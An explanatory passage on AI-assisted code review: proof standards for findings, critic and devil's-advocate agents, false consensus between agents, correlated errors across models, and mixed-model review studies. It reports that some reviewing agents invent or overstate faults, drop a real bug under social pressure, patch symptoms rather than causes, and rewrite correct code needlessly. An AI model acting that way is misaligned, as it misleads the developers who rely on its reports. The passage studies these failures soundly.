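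Blind results improved quickly across models. Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports 13 for Opus 5.5. Strong models evidently infer many rules. But none of the 21 bugs was in code that an AI agent had just written, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a reviewer would make the same misreading as a similar model that wrote the code.

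### Where the rules come from

Some programs have a well-known rule to enforce. The compiler for the Rust programming language must reject any program in the language's "safe" subset that uses memory after releasing it. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel must reject small add-on programs that could read memory they aren't allowed to access. Anthropic's researchers applied the proof method to both and found several dozen violations in the compiler and more than 100 in the verifier. One of the verifier's flaws dated from 2020, and one of the compiler's had gone unnoticed for more than seven years.

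In ordinary software, somebody has to write the rules down. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a good example from blockchain software: any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees when it runs. The rule is one sentence, it doesn't mention any function, and a single counterexample would refute it. Formally proving it on a mathematical model of the system took four person-weeks in 2025, though the company now expects agents to do nearly all such work.

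A model can also propose the rules. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties that should always hold, and writes tests that search for a counterexample. The inference is the weak point, because a real counterexample to a rule the agent made up need not be a bug. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a loop that has the model write down its assumptions and then tests them with generated inputs, which should weed out some made-up rules.

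Past faults are another source of attacks to give the reviewer. At WorkOS, people and a model tested specific attack ideas against a piece of code and found a serious security problem. Models given only a general request to look for security problems in the same code didn't find it. The team then used the problem as a benchmark, rewriting its general instructions wherever a model went wrong until models found the problem fairly reliably. Because the team tuned on only one bug, the revised instructions could easily work better on that bug than on others.

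### What counts as proof

A task with a definite goal makes it possible to demand evidence for each finding. Reviewers commonly offer three kinds, and each leaves something unsettled. The refund fault shows the differences:

| Evidence | For the refund fault | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A cited line | The refund function doesn't check who called it | Whether the code that calls it checks first |
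| A failing test | A test logs in as a customer, requests a refund and receives money | Whether the test expects the right thing |
| A reproduced crash or loss | The same request works on a running copy of the shop | How much harm it can do in real use |

Citing a line takes little effort and is useful because a programmer can see in seconds whether the code is there, but it doesn't establish that the program misbehaves. A failing test shows that the program behaves differently from what the test's writer expected, so a reviewer that has invented a requirement can write a failing test for it. Agents Playbook's *Adversarial Bug-Hunt Pattern* addresses this by accepting a finding only if it has a failing reproduction and no existing test shows that the behavior is intended. The rule works well when people wrote the existing tests. When an AI wrote the tests along with the code, they may contain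 its own misreading of the requirements, and the rule then rejects a valid finding.

A crash is the proof that needs the least interpretation, because programs are almost never meant to crash. Anthropic gave this as its reason for focusing an earlier vulnerability search on memory corruption, which monitoring tools can confirm relatively easily. Teams that accept only crashes as proof will tend to miss faults that don't cause one.

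Proof makes a finding more likely to be right and quicker to check. Under the threshold formula, if a programmer needs two minutes to run a supplied test instead of ten to investigate a claim, the threshold for reporting a 20-minute fault falls from 75% to 55%. The reviewer does the extra work, which for a model usually costs less than a programmer's time.

A proof that a fault exists doesn't show that the fault matters. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes candidate vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%, although these were probably not a random sample. The model had overstated the severity of 13 of 27 that received an official catalog number. It rated a flaw in the software Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3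 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, a sort of fact that seldom appears in the source code.

A patch that stops a crash hasn't necessarily fixed the bug, either. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. The newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the tests that maintainers wrote for the real repair only about 61% of the time. Some patches just blocked the input that triggered the crash. In a loop where one agent reports a crash and another repairs it, reproducing the crash is a good reason to reopen the code, but if the crash no longer reproduces after the patch, that is only weak evidence that the bug is fixed.

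### Running the reviewer's own fix

Jin and Chen, whose experiment showed that asking for explanations and fixes made models reject more correct programs, also built a filter that puts those fixes to use. If a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the exercise's own tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. What happens next depends on which version passes:

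| Original program | Proposed fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix changed nothing, so the filter accepts the program |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke something, so the filter accepts the program |
| Fails | Passes | The complaint stands, and so does the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | The filter drops the additional tests and lets the reviewer judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, the rejection stands |

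Averaged over five models, the false-alarm rate fell from 55% to 16% on one set of exercises, from 69% to 29% on another and from 51% to 24% on the third. Misses rose slightly in most cases. On the first set, the share of correct programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected fell from 46% to 8.7%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. Its d′ rose from about 2.2 to 3.2, a gain that rewording the instructions had not produced.

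The small changes in misses are not reliable. The filter can only overturn rejections, so it cannot reduce misses, yet Gemini's miss rate fell on two of the three sets. Claude's unfiltered miss rate was 46% here but 36% in the main experiment, which used the same prompt and exercises. A ten-point difference between runs could hide a rise of one or two points.

The filter also had an advantage in the experiment that it would lack on a working team. The exercises' own tests defined correctness, so a correct program always passed them. A pull request has normally passed its existing tests before review, so the filter would depend almost entirely on the new tests, which a model writes from the same description that the reviewer may have misread. Even in the experiment, misses rose most on QuixBugs, which had the thinnest tests.

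A true finding could fail this check. Suppose a reviewer reports the thundering herd in the retry function and proposes jitter. Any ordinary test runs only one client, so the original and the fix return the same response. The filter would treat the fix as unnecessary and accept the function. The filter would also discard a real fault that the reviewer diagnosed correctly but repaired badly, since a broken fix counts against the finding. It would therefore be safer to use the filter to lower a finding's priority than to delete it.

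To prove that clients would all retry at once, the reviewer would have to simulate 1,000 of them, make a mock server fail, and record when the retries arrive. This might take a person an hour and an agent far less. The recording would show 1,000 retries arriving at the same instant, but someone would still have to determine how many the real provider can handle.

### Agents that try to refute a finding

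A second agent can also test a finding by looking for evidence against it. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* describes a system that a team built for a program of 22 services, with a reviewer agent and a "developer" agent for each service. The reviewer's instructions, published as *Adversarial Review DNA*, require a specific code path and failure scenario for every finding. The developer agent then tries to defend the code and judges the finding valid, invalid or ambiguous. It must cite specific evidence to call a finding invalid, and ambiguous findings go to a person.

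The published examples show that a reviewer can reason soundly about the code in front of it and still report a false fault if it can't see the rest. One reviewer reported that a database query lacked the protection that keeps each customer's data separate, but the developer agent traced seven related files and found that the service deliberately did this filtering by hand. Another reviewer called a component unused, but the developer agent found it in use in two files outside the diff.

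The team reports that about 7% of findings proved invalid across more than 500 pull requests, compared with 30–60% when a single model reviewed the same repository in one pass. In a detailed sample of nine pull requests, the developer agents upheld 101 findings, refuted eight and left three ambiguous. Typical reviews cost $0.50 to $3.

These figures don't measure precision, because a finding counts as a false alarm only if the developer agent refutes it. So a false alarm that both agents accept counts as valid. The 7% is the share of findings that developer agents refuted, and a less diligent developer agent would have lowered it. The team acknowledges that the figure is self-reported. People on the team check about a tenth of the "invalid" verdicts each week to catch real faults that were wrongly dismissed. The team calls such dismissals the "defense lawyer" problem, because an agent assigned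 to defend the code may get good at finding technical excuses for it. For this reason, developer agents can't dismiss findings from some specialist reviewers, such as the security reviewer. All the agents run on the same underlying model, so they may also make the same mistakes.

This system keeps a finding that names a scenario unless somebody disproves it, whereas Jin and Chen's filter overturns a rejection unless running the code supports it or the result is unclear. This system's rule suits faults that are hard to reproduce, such as a missing safeguard against sending the same email twice, but it lets more false alarms through.

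### Faults that no test can show

A reviewer can prove that a function crashes, but it can't prove in the same way that a design will be hard to maintain, because the harm appears only when someone later changes the code. A missing requirement is hard to prove if the request never mentioned it. If the request said that refunds should send the customer a receipt and no code sends one, the reviewer can quote the request and write a test. If nobody thought of receipts, the reviewer has nothing to quote or test against, and can only ask whether refunds should send one.

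A strict proof rule removes such comments along with the false alarms. In the sample of Microsoft review comments described earlier, only 14% concerned defects, so requiring human reviewers to supply a failing test would have blocked most of their comments. Losing some of those would have done no harm. But a reviewer who cannot raise a design problem directly may report it as a bug, with an artificial test, and the author will then make the test pass without fixing the design.

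*Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* avoids this by giving two verdicts, one on whether the code is correct and one on whether the approach is right. In its example, a pull request limits how often each user can call the system. The code is flawless and well tested, and it adds a new service and database changes, but the system already had a central gateway that limits every call. No failing test would reveal that. The review covers the approach only for the 5–15% of changes that show signs of overbuilding, such as touching three or more services. The objecting agent must then either name a simpler alternative at a particular place in the code or state that it found none.

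Requiring the reviewer to name an alternative is a weaker standard than requiring a crash, but it still makes vague objections difficult. It excludes "this is over-engineered" but allows "the gateway already does this," which a programmer can check in a minute. For correctness, Jin and Chen similarly suggest prompts that separate possible risks from confirmed violations. A team could let only confirmed violations block a merge and send the risks to a person as questions, each with a note on what would settle it.

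Discarding every doubtful finding makes more sense when the reports go to people outside the company. Before reporting bugs from its property-based testing to outside projects, Anthropic had three experts examine each high-priority candidate, for about an hour on average, and dropped any that one of them was unsure about. A company that did this when reviewing its own payment code would miss real faults, and it has less reason to worry about sending false reports to its own engineers.

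### Writing the brief

OpenAI's Codex plugin for Claude Code, published on March 31, 2026, has separate commands for ordinary and adversarial review. The adversarial command, `/codex:adversarial-review`, "questions design decisions and pressure-tests assumptions" (*codex-plugin-cc*, 2026). BestHub's *OpenAI Embeds Codex into Claude Code* adds that it suggests safer or simpler alternatives, and that OpenAI recommends it for changes that are costly to fix after deployment, such as login logic, data migrations and infrastructure scripts. The plugin's documentation, reproduced in WPCode's *Codex plugin for Claude Code*, calls the command a "steerable" review.

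Telling the reviewer what to focus on matters because a general request to challenge the code sets a tone more than it defines a task. ClaudSkills' *Codex Adversarial Review + Double-Check*, a third-party add-on, lets the user append text saying what to focus on. It also warns that the adversarial command "hallucinates more than plain review", so it has a second agent check the findings. OpenAI's *Scan code changes for security* advises users to name the high-risk parts of a change, such as login code, file paths and network requests.

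Published briefs differ most on what the reviewer should do if it finds nothing. One from SharedContext requires at least one issue in every review, even if it is only the nearest thing to a security-relevant assumption. If four changes in 100 are faulty, that rule produces at least 96 comments on sound changes. The same brief raises a finding's severity by one level when two of its reviewing personas report it, so a note becomes a warning if two personas report the same filler issue. The practitioner who published *Adversarial Review*, a long prompt that tells the reviewer to disprove that a change is finished, has run it dozens of times and says it always returns hits. Every one of those changes may have been faulty, but a prompt that reported hits on any change would give the same record.

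By contrast, Engineering11's *Run an adversarial review* sets no quota and accepts a clean verdict if the reviewer shows what it checked. *Ask your AI to refute you not to review you* (2026) gives a reason to prefer this approach: "No defect found in these inputs" shows the reader the limits of the search, which a bare approval does not. The same post assigns each reviewer a single concern, such as security or failure handling, because several reviewers with the same general brief may repeat each other. The reviewer assigned to failure handling found a problem in a program that checks changes before they enter the repository by asking what happens when the checker itself fails.

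Other briefs supply useful pieces. UW-Madison DSI's *Guide* has the user paste in the specification with the diff, and one of its questions, "What happens at 10x scale?", is a general relative of the question about 1,000 clients. skills.sh's *Adversarial Reviewer* tells the reviewer to estimate the size and risk of a change before deciding how deeply to go, and to build sequences of events that end in failure. For the retry function, a brief that combined these pieces might contain the following:

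| Part | For the retry function |
|---|---|
| What the code is for | Repeats calls to the payment provider that failed |
| Rules it must keep | Retries must not prolong an outage; each order is charged once |
| Events to try | 1,000 calls fail in the same second; the provider takes the money but its reply gets lost |
| Evidence | A simulation that records when retries arrive; a test that counts charges |
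| Findings without evidence | List separately, as questions, with what would settle each |
| If nothing breaks | Say which events the reviewer tried |

The second and third rows take the most thought, and whoever fills them in decides which faults the reviewer is likely to find. A brief that lists only known rules would miss whatever its writer hadn't considered. In Anthropic's blind trials, the reviewer found 11 bugs with no rule, so a team has good reason to run an open review as well, preferably before the reviewer sees the list.

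## Assigning a role that must disagree

Even a reviewer with a well-chosen attack decides alone what to report. A team can add another agent to oppose that decision. Assigned dissent means requiring a person or model to argue against a position, whatever they would otherwise conclude. People call the role a devil's advocate. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), traces the name to an office that the Catholic Church created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and abolished in 1983.

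If a reviewer has approved the online shop's refund change and the team wants another view, the team has at least three ways to get one.

| Arrangement | What the second agent sees | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second opinion | The code, without the first verdict | Anything |
| Open debate | The code and the other agent's arguments, over several rounds | Anything, and either agent may change its mind |
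| Assigned dissent | The code and the approval | That the approval is wrong |

If an independent reviewer also approves the change, that is some evidence that the code is sound, because the reviewer could have objected. An assigned dissenter's objection isn't evidence of a fault until someone examines its content, because the dissenter would have objected to any change. The role only guarantees that someone looks for the counterargument. In an open debate, agents can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also persuade each other to accept a wrong conclusion.

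Assigned dissent also differs from skeptical framing because a dissenter opposes another agent's conclusion. When a reviewer reports a fault that isn't there, the dissenter's job is to defend the code.

### Devil's advocates among people

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Nemeth asked whether a devil's advocate works as well as a person who really disagrees.

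In her first experiment, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, and every participant began with a figure below $150,000. The messages from the other three members were preprogrammed. Two of them always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for high compensation, or made identical arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

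Afterward the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly produced more reasons for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would close the gap. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. The researchers compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one version nobody knew the advocate's own opinion, in another everybody knew she disagreed with her argument, and in the third everybody knew she believed it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to more and better solutions. The advocate who was known to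 believe her argument did no better than the other two. Nemeth attributes this to listeners treating someone who is playing a role differently, since they can't persuade that person to change position.

Giving every dissenter the same script isolates the effect of sincerity, but it also removes much of what a devil's advocate does. The role may be most useful for making somebody look for an argument that nobody would otherwise have found, and a scripted advocate doesn't look for one. Nemeth and colleagues measured how an argument affects its listeners. Schwenk's result is therefore compatible with theirs, since a devil's advocate may be better than no opposition and still worse than a real opponent.

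Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, also found that real disagreement works better than assigned disagreement. They studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. People who already favor an option tend to look for information that supports it. Putting members with different preferences in the same group counteracted this tendency more effectively than appointing a devil's advocate did.

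How the advocate argues also matters. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) reports an experiment in which people who read an objective critique of a recommendation made better decisions than people who read an emotional, "carping" one. Face-to-face groups with the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives and reached the worst solutions, yet they needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree.

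Nemeth does credit one form of assigned opposition. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment company that decides to buy a stock, then spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, which the writer has to defend under questioning. She considers this close to sincere dissent and very different from playing devil's advocate for ten minutes.

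The main weakness of assigning a person to disagree is that others may discount the objections as role-play. This may matter less between models, because a coding agent that acts on nearly every comment is unlikely to discount one for that reason. Designers still have to choose between telling an agent to disagree and finding one that actually does. The second option usually means using a different model.

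### An author, a reviewer and a critic

*Adversarial Review*, a 2026 paper by Eric Qiu and Joyce Gill (and not the practitioner's prompt of the same name), tests the first option. All the agents are Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model by late 2026. The protocol works as follows:

1. The author writes the code, or a plan for it.
2. The reviewer reads it and writes a review that ends by approving the code or asking for changes.
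3. The critic receives the same material plus the review, and answers two questions. Is every reported fault real, and did the reviewer miss any? It ends by agreeing or disagreeing.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review, and the critic checks that. They continue until they agree, for at most five rounds.
5. Only then does the author edit the code, and the procedure starts again on the new version.
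6. The loop ends when the reviewer approves at the first attempt and the critic agrees at once.

The author does not change the code during steps 2 to 4, while the other two argue. If it fixed each reported fault immediately, it would sometimes change code that the critic was about to show was correct, and leave the other two arguing about code that no longer existed.

The critic is milder than a devil's advocate because it may agree with the review. Its instructions still require it to look for reasons to disagree, both in what the review reports and in what it leaves out.

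Qiu and Gill compared this protocol with simpler ones on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems with hidden tests. The five-agent method, MARS, has three reviewers that never see each other's work and a "meta-reviewer" that weighs their reviews.

| Method | Agents | All 105 problems solved | 57 hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author alone | 1 | 77% | 35 |
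| Author criticizes its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Author, reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adding one or two reviewers made no measurable difference. An author with one reviewer and a critic solved about ten more problems than the author alone and about five more than MARS.

The gap of five problems is weak evidence. If the two methods had different results on 15 problems and split them 10 to 5, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The gap of ten is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 only about once in 24 comparisons.

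A bigger doubt is whether the critic caused the gain. With one or two reviewers, the author edited its code only once, but with a critic it could keep editing and receiving new reviews until both agents approved. MARS, the only other method that improved on the author alone, allowed two rounds. Repeated revision could therefore explain part of the gain, and the experiment did not test a single reviewer without a critic over the same number of revisions.

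### False consensus

The same protocol did badly when Qiu and Gill tested the reviews themselves. They used SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real pull requests, and had GPT-5.2 match each method's comments with those that human reviewers had made. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. (The online shop's reviewer, with 60% precision and 75% recall, has an F1 of 0.67.)

| Method | F1 |
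|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, original instructions | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Reviewer and critic, revised instructions | 0.533 |

With the original instructions, the reviewer and critic together did worse than the reviewer alone. Qiu and Gill attribute this to false consensus, in which reviewing agents agree on something the evidence does not support. They describe two cases.

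In one pull request, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three hedged concerns of the "this might fail" kind. The critic, which was supposed to filter the review, accepted all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. A formatting step turned each item into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. F1 on that pull request was 0.250.

In the other case, the reviewer approved the change, and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill checked by hand and found to be real. The reviewer answered with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. F1 was 0.286, while MARS, whose reviewers can't argue with each other, caught the bug and scored 0.667.

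The protocol can only finish when the agents agree, which puts pressure on both of them to settle. The easiest way to settle was to accept everything in the first case and to drop the objection in the second. A reader of the final review may mistake the two agents' agreement for two independent checks. The 80 agents that unanimously reported a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL are a more extreme example.

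Qiu and Gill's remedy changes only the instructions. The critic must now end with one of three verdicts:

| Critic's verdict | What it means | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every finding is real and nothing is missing | Keep all findings as they are |
| Disagree, with evidence | The critic cites code that contradicts a finding | Revise or drop the finding |
| Disagree, with a concern | The critic doubts a finding but can't point to contradicting code | Cite code that confirms the finding and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

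The third verdict lets a critic express doubt without having to win an argument immediately. It also puts the burden of proof on the reviewer, who must now turn a hedged concern into a specific claim or drop it. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533.

The revised instructions, however, tell the reviewer to include any bug that the critic says was missed, whatever the verdict, so a bug the critic invented could still enter the review unchallenged. The agents also settle concerns by citing code, which is weaker proof than running it.

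The improvement also comes partly from how the researchers tested it. They read failures from these 100 pull requests, wrote new instructions to prevent them, and measured the new instructions on the same 100. They didn't revise the other methods this way. With so few pull requests, a lead of 0.03 over two independent reviewers could easily disappear on new ones. In the researchers' favor, they made only one revision and wrote a general rule rather than one about particular bugs. The rise from last place to first is good evidence that the rule fixed something, but it doesn't establish that a critic beats a second independent reviewer.

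A correct comment lowers F1 if no human reviewer made it, so some of the "fabricated" comments may have been useful.

### Dissent on whole repositories

Qiu and Gill then tested the protocol on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, an agent has to find the fault and write a patch that passes hidden tests. This time Claude Code received the protocol as a text document and ran the review itself.

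| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Author alone | 71.6% |
| MARS | 72.6% |
| Author, reviewer and critic | 75.2% |

The critic's method solved 18 more issues than the author alone but used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Each additional issue took as many tokens as nearly 100 ordinary attempts. The sample is larger than before, but the effect is smaller. If the two methods had different results on 100 issues, the split would be 59 to 41, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 11 comparisons.

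This run used the original instructions, so it doesn't test the remedy for false consensus. The agent also had to write a plan and submit it to the reviewer and critic before editing any code. The author alone and MARS had no planning stage, so planning may account for some of the 18 issues.

In one solved issue, clearing a chart in the plotting library Matplotlib made hidden labels reappear. The author alone wrote a 45-line patch that hid the labels again after the reset, and MARS wrote a 50-line patch that did the same. Both failed the hidden tests. In the three-role protocol, the reviewer initially favored this approach too, but the critic objected. The author then repaired the reset itself in about 20 lines, and that patch passed.

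An issue in the astronomy library Astropy shows the opposite. The task was to add one option to a function that writes tables. Working alone, the author did this in 24 lines and passed the tests. Under the protocol, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called the read function separately, and the critic didn't reject the question as outside the request. The author then added a new read function, removed a setting that other code relied on, and failed the tests.

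The reviewer's question was reasonable, and a person might have asked it too. But the critic was instructed to check only whether reported faults were real and whether the reviewer had missed any, so nobody was responsible for asking whether the change needed this. Qiu and Gill suggest a critic that checks scope but haven't tested one.

### Why agreement between similar models proves little

False consensus arises when agents influence each other. Two reviewers that never communicate can also make the same mistake, because the same kinds of fault are hard for both to detect.

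Let m be the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and let r be the correlation between their misses. When r is 0, knowing that one reviewer missed a fault says nothing about the other. When r is 1, they miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 30% of faults, m² is 9% and m × (1 − m) is 21%, which gives:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both reviewers miss |
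|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches 70% of all faults, but only 35% of those the first missed. Its agreement with the first reviewer is therefore worth about half as much as an independent reviewer's.

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review of routine changes should end. To reduce the risk of missed faults, he proposes that several independent agents, possibly based on different models, must all approve a change. He concedes that a model may overlook the same weaknesses that it tends to write. Requiring every agent to approve also blocks more correct changes. Two reviewers that each wrongly object to 20% of correct changes will together block 36% of them if their errors are independent, and 28% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Correlation reduces these false alarms,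 but it also reduces the number of additional faults that a second reviewer catches.

In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the software developer Danjou uses many agents but does not rely on their agreement. His reviewers share a base model and therefore blind spots, so he treats each finding as a possible fault to check. He trusts his own final review and automated tests that he has read himself.

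*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. The last finding gives reason to doubt that better models will make consensus safer. The study used mostly multiple-choice questions, where agreement on a wrong answer is easy to measure.

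When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In code review, a team can keep a lone reviewer's objection and run the code on the input the reviewer named, a check that legal questions don't allow.

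### Mixing models

If similar models share blind spots, a reviewer from another developer should find faults that a model misses in its own work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total.

A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Only 35 were the same, so together they found 85 (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two sessions of Claude. This is encouraging for mixed review, although Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 errors, more than the 54 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3.

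Part of the gain came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer on these texts. On the 29 texts with complete results, two sessions of GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. On the Python code, Claude was better at reviewing Claude's work, with an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions and 37.2% when GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. About 9% of the false alarms from other developers' models came from bias in the reviewer's own training, most often a claim that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

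Song acknowledges weaknesses in the study. The model that planted the errors also served as the same-model reviewer. A program matched findings to errors partly by comparing words with a Korean answer key, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered Claude's count. The headline result also came from one of the best of several possible pairings.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested mixing models on code they could run. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (in OpenAI's Codex) each wrote solutions to 116 LiveCodeBench problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's without running any code, and wrote a final program for each.

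| Author | Reviewer | Wrong solutions repaired | Correct solutions broken | Solved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

Both mixed pairs had the same two models, but one gained 18 points and the other lost almost nine. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, so the results fit a simple rule that a stronger model helps a weaker one. No combination beat Claude working alone. Not every repair took much insight, since one that the researchers inspected only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading the program.

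*TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, June 2026) combined three models. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote technical documents, and two smaller or different models critiqued them, one as a "devil's advocate" on engineering and the other as a "proposal destroyer" looking for crashes and data loss. When DeepSeek rejected a suggestion, a model judged the dispute. The study ran five tasks five times in each of three configurations, for a total of 75 runs.

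| Task | Change in score against the author alone |
|---|---|
| Security audit | +27.6% |
| Code generation | +20.8% |
| Architecture design | +15.6% |
| Proposal review | −0.8% |
| Requirements analysis | −7.5% |

The overall gain was 10.1%, at seven times the price. On requirements analysis, the reviewers removed needed content, such as a module for analyzing users' sentiment, and the completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. When the engineering reviewer was told to look for missing requirements instead, the gap narrowed but did not close.

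The loss on requirements is more instructive than the gain, because the gain depends on doubtful scoring. DeepSeek wrote the documents and was also the main judge of the final versions. The second judge, which was also one of the reviewers, put the gain at 2.7%, which was not statistically significant. The scores covered completeness, depth, feasibility, novelty and clarity, so a gain on "code generation" doesn't mean the code worked better. The dispute procedure had a similar flaw, since according to the published scheme DeepSeek rejected the second reviewer's suggestions and then judged the disputes over them. Authors won 58% of the 212 disputes, reviewers won 15%, and the rest ended in compromise.

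The newest evidence suggests that mixing models can create disagreement without adding knowledge about which code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one by the same author. The four Claude models and three others were lenient, accepting 77–95% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were strict, rejecting 41–58% of the correct ones.

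The researchers measured discrimination with Youden's J, the share of wrong code that a reviewer rejects minus the share of correct code that it rejects. Guessing gives 0, and the online shop's reviewer would score about 0.42. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. A Claude reviewer and a GPT reviewer would often disagree about this code, but mostly because one has a high threshold and the other a low one, so their disagreement would be little evidence of independent insight. The reviewers had limited information, and more might have helped, as it did in other experiments.

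### When the code is correct

The test of a dissenting role is how it handles correct code. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer always had to produce a final program. It could return the original, but it never had to decide separately whether to intervene. In the cases the researchers read, GPT-5.5 tended to discard the author's approach and start over when it was unsure. On one problem, it replaced a correct method for finding medians with a different one that failed. The researchers did not count such rewrites, so this tendency is an impression.

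The table of repairs shows when this habit does net harm. As a reviewer of Claude's work, GPT-5.5 repaired 30% of the wrong solutions and broke 12% of the correct ones. At those rates, review does more good than harm only if more than about 29% of the solutions are initially wrong, and only 9% of Claude's were. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's work, the break-even point was about 7%, and 28% of the solutions were wrong. The first estimate rests on only ten wrong solutions, but in general, a reviewer that makes needless changes becomes more harmful as authors improve.

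A critic should therefore have an acceptable answer for every situation, including the one where it has nothing to add. For the shop's refund change, the permitted answers could be these:

| What the critic may say | What must come with it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| I found no fault | The routes and inputs it examined | The code stays as it is |
| This finding is wrong | The check that the reviewer overlooked | The reviewer drops or corrects the finding |
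| The review missed a fault | A request that gets a customer a refund | The reviewer tries the request before adding the fault |
| I doubt this finding but can't refute it | What would settle it | The reviewer settles it with code, or a person gets it as a question |
| This is true but nobody asked for it | The wording of the original request | It becomes a separate task |

The last row would have stopped the Astropy change from growing. The third row closes the gap in Qiu and Gill's revised instructions, which let the critic add its own findings without a check. None of the answers allows the critic to edit the code, and each one is about a particular claim, which should also discourage the petty criticism that worked so poorly among people.

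Qiu and Gill's loop ends only if the reviewer immediately approves the code and the critic immediately agrees. If the reviewer raises a false alarm on 20% of correct code and the critic wrongly objects to 10% of sound approvals, 28% of correct versions go back for another round, and each round gives the author another chance to break something. It would be safer to stop as soon as the agents have settled every finding and none remains, even if they had to argue first.

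A critic that is allowed to agree can do so to avoid work. Under the first row, a critic that agrees must therefore list the routes and inputs it examined, like any reviewer that finds no faults. If it lists two routes to the refund function, a programmer who knows of a third can see what it left out.

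## Training a model to find faults

The instructions, briefs and roles described so far don't change the model. To make fault-finding a lasting habit, a developer has to reward it during training. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which scores the model's many attempts at a task. Scoring is difficult because a person or an automated system has to decide whether each of thousands of findings is true.

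### CriticGPT and planted faults

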